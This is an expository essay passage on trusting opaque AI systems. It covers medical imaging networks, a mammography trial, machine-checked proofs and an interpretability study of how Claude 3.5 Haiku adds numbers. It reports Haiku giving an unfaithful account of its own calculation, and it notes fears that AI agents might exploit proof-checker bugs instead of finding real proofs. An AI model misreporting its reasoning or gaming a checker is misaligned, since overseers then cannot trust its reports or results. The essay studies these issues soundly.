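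Probes like those used on AlphaZero could easily have missed the problem. A probe for whether a group of stones is safe might score very well on positions from ordinary games, because threatened rings are so rare in them. The researchers would then have had good evidence that the network represents the safety of groups, and no sign that it misjudges rings.

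## A network that reads sex from retinal photographs

A strong Go player can recognise a threatened ring once somebody points it out, but eye doctors did not know that photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, could reveal a patient's sex until researchers at Google trained a network to predict it. Doctors use these photographs to find signs of diabetes and other diseases.

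### What the network could predict

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, wanted to estimate the risk of heart disease from photographs of the retina, where blood vessels are directly visible. They trained ten networks, each with 22 million weights, on photographs from 284,335 patients and averaged their predictions. They tested the averaged predictions on 12,026 British volunteers and 999 patients of an American eye-screening service.

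The network's age predictions for the British group were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age for everyone. For sex, the AUC was 0.97 in both groups, which means the network ranked a man's photograph and a woman's correctly in 97% of pairs. The share of single photographs labelled correctly is usually lower. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* with their own network, which was trained on fewer photographs and identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time.

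Poplin and colleagues did not test any doctors. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) describes a later test in which 26 ophthalmologists saw 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, and 31 people with no experience of such photographs scored 52.0%. AUC also measures the share of pairs ordered correctly, so these scores correspond to an AUC of about 0.52, compared with the network's 0.97 on different photographs.

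### Heat maps of the pixels that matter

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. One way to make one is to cover a small patch with a grey square, run the network again and record how much the score changes, then repeat this with the square in every other position. Suppose a photograph scores 0.90 for "male". The score falls to 0.60 when the square covers the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but only to 0.89 when the square is near the edge. The map then shows the disc in a strong colour and the edge in a faint one. Other methods use the network's weights to calculate how much a slight change in each area would alter the score.

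Dieck and colleagues made such maps for 120 photographs. The area around the disc stood out in 80% of them, and the centre of the macula, the region of sharpest vision, in about half. This narrows the search, but a grey square hides the disc's size, outline, brightness and branching vessels all at once. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made this objection to medical heat maps in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A map marks a region but doesn't identify what in that region mattered, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. The highlighted patch in the husky photograph was informative only because it contained little except snow.

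The heat maps that Poplin and colleagues published came from separate, smaller networks, so they may not apply to the ones that scored 0.97. Ophthalmologists who studied the maps without knowing what each network predicted found that the maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc.

Eye doctors proposed many explanations, including the thickness of the optic nerve and traces of mascara, and Dieck and colleagues tested several. In most women, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random, which might leave a patchwork in the retina that men lack. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so lack the patchwork too. A network that relied on it should have classified them as male, but it classified 33 of 36 photographs of their retinas as female, so the researchers rejected the idea. They also marked the optic disc and the fovea (the centre of the macula) in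 15,000 photographs, but the sizes of these features and the distance between them overlapped too much between the sexes to be useful.

The researchers had more success with the angles between the vessels that leave the disc. They put a tutorial and a quiz online, and 210 people completed the quiz. The average score was 54%, slightly but reliably better than chance, and the best scores were around 70%. The network's score of 82.9% suggests that it also used something the tutorial left out.

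### From pictures to tested hypotheses

Delavari and colleagues used images generated from a network only as a source of hypotheses, which they then tested on other patients. They trained their network on healthy eyes so that it could not rely on differences in eye disease between men and women. Besides making heat maps, they changed the pixels of photographs step by step to raise the network's output for "male" or "female". The "male" versions acquired thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper optic disc, while in the "female" versions the disc faded. From these images they drew up 14 measurable hypotheses, for example that men have larger discs, more branches in their vessels and a darker area around the disc.

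They measured these things in 100 new photographs and found nine of the 14 differences, then tested those nine on another 400 photographs and confirmed five. In men the area around the disc was darker, the vessels were longer in total and had more branches and more branching points, and they covered more of one quarter of the retina. The larger disc in men, among the clearest results of the first test, was not confirmed in the second. The second test was needed because checking for 14 unrelated differences at the usual 5% threshold gives about an even chance of "finding" at least one, even if none exist.

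The confirmed differences are small. Men's vessels had 351 branches on average and women's 335, with a typical spread of about 60 within each sex. Given one man's eye and one woman's, someone who picked the eye with more branches as the man's would be right only about 58% of the time.

The researchers then taught the differences to their ophthalmologists and novices in about 15 minutes, using a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with answers. Afterwards the ophthalmologists chose correctly in 65.9% of new trials and the novices in 66.2%, so years of examining retinas gave no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with the novices who quickly learned to sex chicks. But unlike the chick experiment, this one had no group that received no instructions, so we can't tell how much the participants learned from the presentation and how much from the 50 answers.

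It is also uncertain how well these differences explain the network. The network had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another, close to what the trained participants achieved. This fits the idea that the participants had learned what the network used, but two methods can be equally accurate and rely on different things. A more direct test would be to brighten the area around a man's optic disc and check whether the network's score for "male" falls. Delavari and colleagues trained their network on only 3,306 photographs, against about 1.8 million for Poplin and colleagues, so most of the gap between its 0.73 and their 0.97 remains unexplained. *Evolution of Oculomics*, a 2026 review of what eyes reveal about general health, still lists age and sex among the things human experts cannot discern in retinal scans.

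Such work aims to find signs of disease. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), much of the same team used networks and explanation tools to look for differences in how diabetes damages men's and women's eyes. Doctors do not currently consider such differences in diagnosis.

### Race from X-rays

Nobody is harmed when a network recognises a patient's sex in a photograph already labelled with it, but the ability to recognise race is more troubling. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, although radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in such images. For chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.95 and 0.99, and it stayed at 0.96 or above on X-rays from other hospitals. It was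 0.91 for hand X-rays and 0.84 for mammograms.

The researchers tested the obvious explanations by giving a model only the information in question, or by removing it from the X-rays.

| What the model could use | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| The patient's diseases | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Chest X-rays with bone density information removed | 0.94 to 0.96 |

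None of these comes close to explaining the result. Cropping the images or adding noise did not remove the information, and the networks could detect it in every part of the body they were shown and in both coarse and fine detail. A heat map is little help here because the information is not confined to one region.

Banerjee and colleagues also took a network they had trained to detect disease, kept its weights fixed and replaced only its last layer with one trained to predict race. The modified network predicted race with an AUC of 0.86. Like the probes in AlphaZero, this result shows that the original network contained information about race, but not that it used that information to diagnose disease.

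Such a network might use race without anyone noticing. If it missed a disease more often in Black patients, a radiologist checking its work could not see the pattern, because she can't see race in the image. The developers could not remove race by deleting a column or setting a weight to zero, as the pneumonia team could with asthma. A hospital that knows its patients' race can still compare the network's error rates across groups without understanding what causes any difference. But Banerjee and colleagues found that the public documents for AI products cleared by the US regulator did not give results for the relevant groups.

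### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that it is acceptable for doctors to rely on accurate systems they cannot explain, because they have long relied on drugs they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows why.

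London adds that choosing a less accurate model can lead to deaths. If an opaque program finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 87, a hospital that picks the readable one misses three more cancers in every 100. He argues that a general preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect benefits that outweigh such losses.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, agree that the comparison with drugs counts against banning opaque systems altogether. But they deny that it settles which kind to prefer, because patients benefit only if doctors respond well to a program's findings. They cite research in which experts rejected an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially when they found it opaque. If doctors wrongly dismiss ten of the opaque program's 90 findings but only three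 of the readable one's 87, they will treat 80 cancers with the opaque program and 84 with the readable one. Preferring the more accurate program would then leave four more cancers untreated.

They also point out that doctors want different things from a program. In one set of interviews, some pathologists wanted it only to mark suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves. Such a doctor may gain more from knowing why the program marked an area than from slightly better accuracy. An opaque program also helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it, even if they are wrong to distrust it.

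Hatherley and colleagues think that adding explanations to an opaque program is a poor substitute, because explaining why a program gave an answer does not justify the answer. For example, a highlighted area on a breast scan gives a doctor who disagrees with the program little reason to change her mind.

Studies would have to measure how often doctors dismiss good advice, and the results may not favour readable systems. The clinicians who diagnosed respiratory failure with a biased model made the opposite mistake and followed bad advice, even though it came with explanations. London's comparison with drugs is also weaker than it may seem, because modern regulators approve a drug they don't understand after trials of what happens to patients who take it. A high AUC doesn't measure patients' outcomes, so both sides have reason to want a trial of what happens to patients when doctors use the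 program.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers have run such a trial, called MASAI, in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual two readings or AI-supported screening, in which a program determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images and helped them spot cancers. After 19 exclusions, 53,043 women remained in the AI group and 52,872 in the other, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

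*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the latest results. It counts interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Counting these cancers is a better test of a program than measuring its agreement with radiologists, because the count includes cancers that everyone missed.

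| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that the AI group's rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher than the other group's. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the result met that criterion. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

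The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The published figures imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, a difference of about 80, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which screening had missed (82 against 93). Some of the extra cancers found might have caused symptoms only after the trial stopped recording them, and others might never have caused any. The gain was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest ones, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue, so it is less likely to consist mainly of harmless findings. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results, which showed 44% less reading work for the radiologists.

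MASAI supports London, since it gives doctors the same kind of reason to rely on a program as they have to rely on lithium. It also meets Hatherley and colleagues' demand for evidence about doctors and program together. In 2022 they reported little sign that even very accurate medical AI benefited patients, but in this trial any distrust of the program did not cancel out its advantages. No group in the trial used a readable, less accurate program, so the trial can't show whether one would have served the women better.

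The radiologists could also check the program's work to some extent. At least one of them read every mammogram, and a radiologist can look at a marked spot and judge whether it resembles a tumour. An ophthalmologist has no comparable sign to look for when a network classifies a retina as a man's. The trial therefore supports using an opaque program under human readers much more strongly than using one alone.

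### When the scanners or the patients change

A trial measures how well a program performed with certain machines, patients and doctors. If a hospital buys new scanners or starts screening a different population, the result may no longer apply, and it can be hard to predict which changes will matter when nobody knows what the program relies on.

The networks that identified race from chest X-rays did almost as well at other hospitals, but the AUC of those that used chest CT scans fell from 0.96 to between 0.87 and 0.90. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network whose accuracy fell from 86.5% on the British volunteers to 78.6% on 252 photographs from a specialist eye hospital. At that hospital, its accuracy was still 85.4% for healthy eyes but only 69.4% for eyes with a diseased fovea. The change in patients therefore seems to have mattered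 more than any change of camera, although 252 photographs is a small sample.

An engineer who knew that a network used the darkness of the area around the optic disc would expect a camera with a brighter flash to cause errors. A hospital without such knowledge has to keep measuring how well its program performs. Interval cancers reveal problems slowly, because they take up to two years to appear. A quicker check would be to have a second radiologist read a random sample of the mammograms that the program assigns to only one, and to count the cancers that the first missed.

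The doctors may change as well. After ten years of working with a reliable program, radiologists may look less closely at the images it rates as safe than the radiologists in the trial did. They could then miss more cancers even if the program is no worse than before.

### Finding the basis of an Alzheimer's test

The neuroscience company Prima Mente built a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood. It investigated what the model relied on only after the model worked, and hired Goodfire to do so. In the companies' January 2026 account, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire explains that Prima Mente needed to narrow down the possible signals so that it could test them in the laboratory and move towards approval by the US regulator.

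Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion weights and takes in the sequence of these fragments and their methylation, small chemical marks that affect which genes are active. A second network combines the model's outputs for a person's fragments into a prediction. The researchers trained that network on 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from another study.

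Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire expected Pleiades to rely on it. Probes showed that the model represented both the methylation and the length of each fragment. To find out which of these the diagnosis depended on, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity of the first into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

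The team tested this finding by building a readable model, a logistic regression that used only fragment lengths. They kept 11 of 2,478 candidate measurements. On the 25 new people, this model had an AUC of 0.78. A similar model based on methylation alone scored 0.55, and one that used both scored 0.84. The combined model did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it had not simply learned to recognise any brain disease.

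These figures are very uncertain because they come from so few people. The 95% confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the data do not firmly establish that length is the better guide. The account also comes from two companies with an interest in the result, though they are open about its limits. Even knowing that the model uses fragment length, we still don't know whether the fragments are changed by Alzheimer's or by how the samples were collected.

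Other scientists can measure fragment length without the model, unlike the cues for race in an X-ray. They can look for the same difference in new patients' blood, and store samples from healthy people in different ways to see whether handling alone changes the lengths.

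## Mathematical insight and proofs checked by machine

Mathematicians can also test a claim without knowing how anyone came to believe it. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with little formal training, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas, mostly without proofs. Hardy brought him to England but kept asking for the proofs. Hardy later wrote that Ramanujan reached his results by "mingled argument, intuition, and induction" and could not coherently explain how. Much of Ramanujan's skill was therefore tacit, like a chick sexer's.

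### From a pattern to a proof

A partition of a whole number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring their order. The number 4 has five partitions (4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1), so mathematicians write p(4) = 5. In a table of the first 200 partition numbers, Ramanujan noticed that p(4) = 5, p(9) = 30 and p(14) = 135 are all divisible by 5. So is every fifth number after them in the table, making 40 cases in all.

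Forty cases do not prove a rule. Ramanujan, whose table stopped at 200, also guessed a wider rule about divisibility by powers of 5, 7 and 11, which implied that p(243) is divisible by 343 (7 × 7 × 7). In 1934, after Ramanujan's death, Sarvadaman Chowla looked up p(243) in a longer table and found 133,978,259,344,888, which is divisible by 49 but not by 343.

Ramanujan did prove the rule about 5. His proof starts from a formula of Euler's that packs all the partition numbers into one infinite sum:

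p(0) + p(1)q + p(2)q² + … = 1 / P, where P = (1 − q)(1 − q²)(1 − q³)…

Multiplying both sides by q makes p(4), p(9) and p(14) the coefficients of q⁵, q¹⁰ and q¹⁵. Only divisibility by 5 matters here, and for that purpose Ramanujan could replace q / P with q × P⁴. If 5 divides the coefficients of q⁵, q¹⁰, q¹⁵ and so on in the second expression, it also divides them in the first. Known formulas turn q × P⁴ into a sum of terms, one for each pair of whole numbers m and k. Each term is q to some power e, multiplied by 2k + 1 or −(2k + 1), and the numbers satisfy

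8e − 10m² − 5 = 2(m + 1)² + (2k + 1)²

If e is a multiple of 5, so is the left side, and therefore the right side. A square leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 5, and twice a square leaves 0, 2 or 3. The two remainders can add to a multiple of 5 only if both are 0, so 5 divides 2k + 1, which is the size of the term's coefficient. This argument covers every fifth partition number, including those beyond the table.

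Ramanujan's intuition failed him more seriously over prime numbers. He told Hardy he had a formula for how many primes lie below any given number, and that its error would stay small no matter how large the number. One of his formulas correctly gives 168 primes below 1,000, but it is off by 29 at a million and by 1,828 at ten billion, and the errors eventually exceed any limit. Hardy explained that Ramanujan's theory would have been right if the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed, had no complex zeros, but it has infinitely many.

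### Trusting a proof whoever found it

A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by logic from earlier steps or from accepted starting points. Anyone who has checked a proof can believe its result, wherever it came from, as with the factors of 8,051. Unlike a factorisation, a proof can settle infinitely many cases. KataGo's record could not rule out defeat by a kind of opponent it had not faced, but a valid proof about all partition numbers covers every one of them.

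A proof shows why a theorem is true. It usually doesn't faithfully explain the discoverer's thinking, but that doesn't make the theorem any less trustworthy.

The weak point in relying on a proof is that the people checking it can miss mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

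### The four-colour theorem and Thurston's reply

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer showed that a four-colouring of a smaller map would yield one for the whole map, which contradicts the supposition, so no map needs five colours. The computation took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

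The remedy was a formal proof, which Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) defines as a proof checked exhaustively, generally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales wanted one because, after years of work, the referees of his 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres were only 99% certain that it was right. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* dates the formal verification of the four-colour theorem, led by Georges Gonthier, to 2005. Readers then had to trust only a general proof checker that other mathematicians also used, rather than Appel and Haken's special-purpose programs.

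William Thurston, a leading geometer, thought that doubts about correctness had never been the main cause of the unease. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he wrote that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He held that the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding. As a young man he had proved a series of strong results about foliations, a way of slicing up curved spaces, and written them up in a style that outsiders found forbidding. Other mathematicians left the field or warned students away from it, partly because they believed he was leaving little in it to prove. He concluded that he had given them theorems when they also needed his ways of thinking.

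### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks every step. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, points out that the kernel is conventional software that follows fixed rules. Using it to check a neural network's proof is therefore less circular than it sounds.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided the kernel has no relevant bug and nobody has added an extra axiom. But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, someone trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, might mistakenly write that for every such number n there are numbers a and b such that, *if* both are prime, they add up to n. This is trivially true,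 because we can choose a = 4, which isn't prime, so the condition is never met. Lean would accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproved.

Bugs in the kernel became a concern in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a brief spike in bugs found in Lean and rival checkers, and a fear that AI agents would exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. He had not seen an agent do this unprompted. In response, he built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement.

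### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

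About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on his blog, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London warns that AI-generated code needs several tests before anyone relies on it. He adds that in November nobody had run them systematically on this collection. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on Mastodon, Buzzard says that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture.

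The results without Lean code depend on human readers to check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

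Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders have no useful track record for judging the unchecked papers, because the company chose which results to release and nobody knows how often the model produces a convincing but wrong proof.

### Checking the wrong thing

Even good Lean code can mislead people about what someone has proved. In September OpenAI released a paper and Lean code for its solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the paper and the code do not match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician who studied the paper to learn why the verified result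 holds would then be studying a different, unverified argument.

Another dispute concerns OpenAI's claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of a problem with a $1 million prize. Peter Woit of Columbia University, a persistent critic of hype in physics, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves a weak form of existence that the official problem description explicitly excludes. If he is right, the proof may be valid even though OpenAI misdescribed what it proves.

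The best example of thorough checking so far is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros that Ramanujan's theory of primes left out. The conjecture is that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part ½, which keeps the irregularities in the primes within narrow limits. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with the company's model Claude.

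Volunteers had certified it by the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the proof met:

- The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
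- Several separately written checkers, including con-leche, accept the proof.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis the year before, so nobody could have altered it to fit this proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that one independent checker verified all of it in about 28 minutes.

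### Proofs that are correct but not understood

Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert on the parts Claude worked out. He based his account of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The theorem is as secure as any in mathematics even if that account is wrong. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was thrilled by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it yet.

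One of OpenAI's October papers claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, but the proof was still unverified in late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says the result removes technical difficulties from his work, but he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays his remarks from the Financial Times, also cites Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London. Like Thurston, she thinks mathematics has always been about building and understanding structures, so mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as that it is.

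Kim's position shows what mathematicians can do with a proof they do not understand. Once a theorem is secure, anyone may use it in another proof, and every result that assumed the Riemann Hypothesis now stands without that assumption. But mathematicians who do not understand the proof cannot easily apply its method to a different problem, or see which conditions they could relax. Poor writing adds to the difficulty. In an essay reprinted as Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who could not follow OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems.

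Human mathematics was never fully understood either. In Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, Buzzard said in 2019 that probably nobody, alive or dead, had known every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that mathematicians accepted it on the word of senior colleagues. Formal checking can help people understand a proof. When Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Developers can train models to write solutions that are easier to check, but someone still has to work through a proof to understand it.

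### Decisions without a checker

Most decisions have no equivalent of Lean's proof checker. Mathematicians agree on exact definitions and on what counts as a valid step, so a theorem's truth depends only on those definitions and rules. Doctors cannot deduce from axioms whether a pneumonia patient will be safe at home.

Formal proof can help a little with such decisions, because Lean's developers originally designed it to verify that software works as intended. A bank could prove, for example, that its loan program never reads an applicant's ethnicity. But the program might still read applicants' postcodes and refuse most people from one ethnic group. To detect that, the bank would need data on who lives in each area and whom it has refused, which a proof cannot provide.

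## A language model explains how it added 36 and 59

Anyone can check that 36 + 59 = 95, so nobody needs to know how a computer did the sum before trusting the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from October 2024, added the two numbers. A language model is a neural network that writes its answers by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Haiku got the sum right, but the explanation it gave did not match the steps the researchers had found.

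### Two paths to 95

Most people learn to add 36 and 59 in columns. Six and nine make 15, so they write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They have to add the ones column first, because the tens column includes the carried 1.

The researchers found two parallel paths in Haiku. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The feature labels are approximate. The researchers chose them by running all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and seeing which ones activated each feature.

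Each path raises the scores of some possible answers. Suppose the first path raises the score of every number from 88 to 96, and the second raises the scores of 5, 15, 25 and so on. Only 95 gets a boost from both, so it scores highest. Neither path carries a 1. The rough estimate uses both full numbers, so it already includes whatever the ones digits add to the tens.

The feature for a 6 together with a 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such entries because a single unit, which passes on its weighted total only if that is positive, cannot recognise a sum directly. Suppose a unit should respond whenever two digits add up to 5, and let a(x) and b(y) be what the first and second digits contribute to its total. Then

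[a(1) + b(4)] + [a(2) + b(3)] = [a(1) + b(3)] + [a(2) + b(4)]

The unit should respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left must be positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive too, so the unit will wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. A unit that responds to only one pair of digits avoids this problem, and later units can combine the outputs of several such units.

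Haiku uses the same table entry in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

### Tracing a path and altering it

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be hard to read. The team instead trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They dropped the small contributions and grouped similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

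The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. To test it, the researchers changed the activity of features in the original model. For example, the graph suggested that Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first arriving at Texas. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

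The researchers tested the addition paths in the same way. Suppressing the feature for a last digit of 6 shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the numbers disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last digit. In column addition, disrupting the ones would also disrupt the carried 1, and therefore the tens. Here each path kept working when the other was disrupted, which is evidence that Haiku was not adding in columns.

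The wrong answers are harder to interpret. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain only one of them. The model gave 98 when the 6 was suppressed, which is consistent with adding 9 to 9, but it gave 91 when the 9 was suppressed, and adding 6 to 6 would have given 92.

### The model's own account

After Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked it how it got that. It replied that it added the ones, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The researchers also traced how it produced 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

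The model's explanation is plausible but does not accurately describe how it added the numbers. It did combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit, but the researchers found no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arose because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating its training texts, in which people describe adding in columns, and it could imitate them without describing its own calculation accurately. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights to make correct answers more likely, whatever method produced them. Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar account of people who explain their choices with ideas common in their culture.

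Such an explanation can still be right when the model's method happens to resemble the human one. In another test, the researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances and explained that her symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The trace showed active features for preeclampsia, although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. Its explanation was correct about an important step, but the model could have learned it from medical textbooks, as it learned to mention the carried 1 from arithmetic textbooks. One correct explanation is therefore not evidence that a model can report how it works.

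### Adding on circles

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, adds numbers. Llama represents a number by its position on several circles, each of which records the remainder after dividing by a different number. On the circle for 10, for instance, 7, 17 and 27 share one position, as 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. do on a clock.

To add 6 and 8, a part of the model's 18th layer solves a small problem on each circle:

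| Circle | 6 | 8 | Sum on this circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder after dividing by 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Remainder after dividing by 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Remainder after dividing by 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

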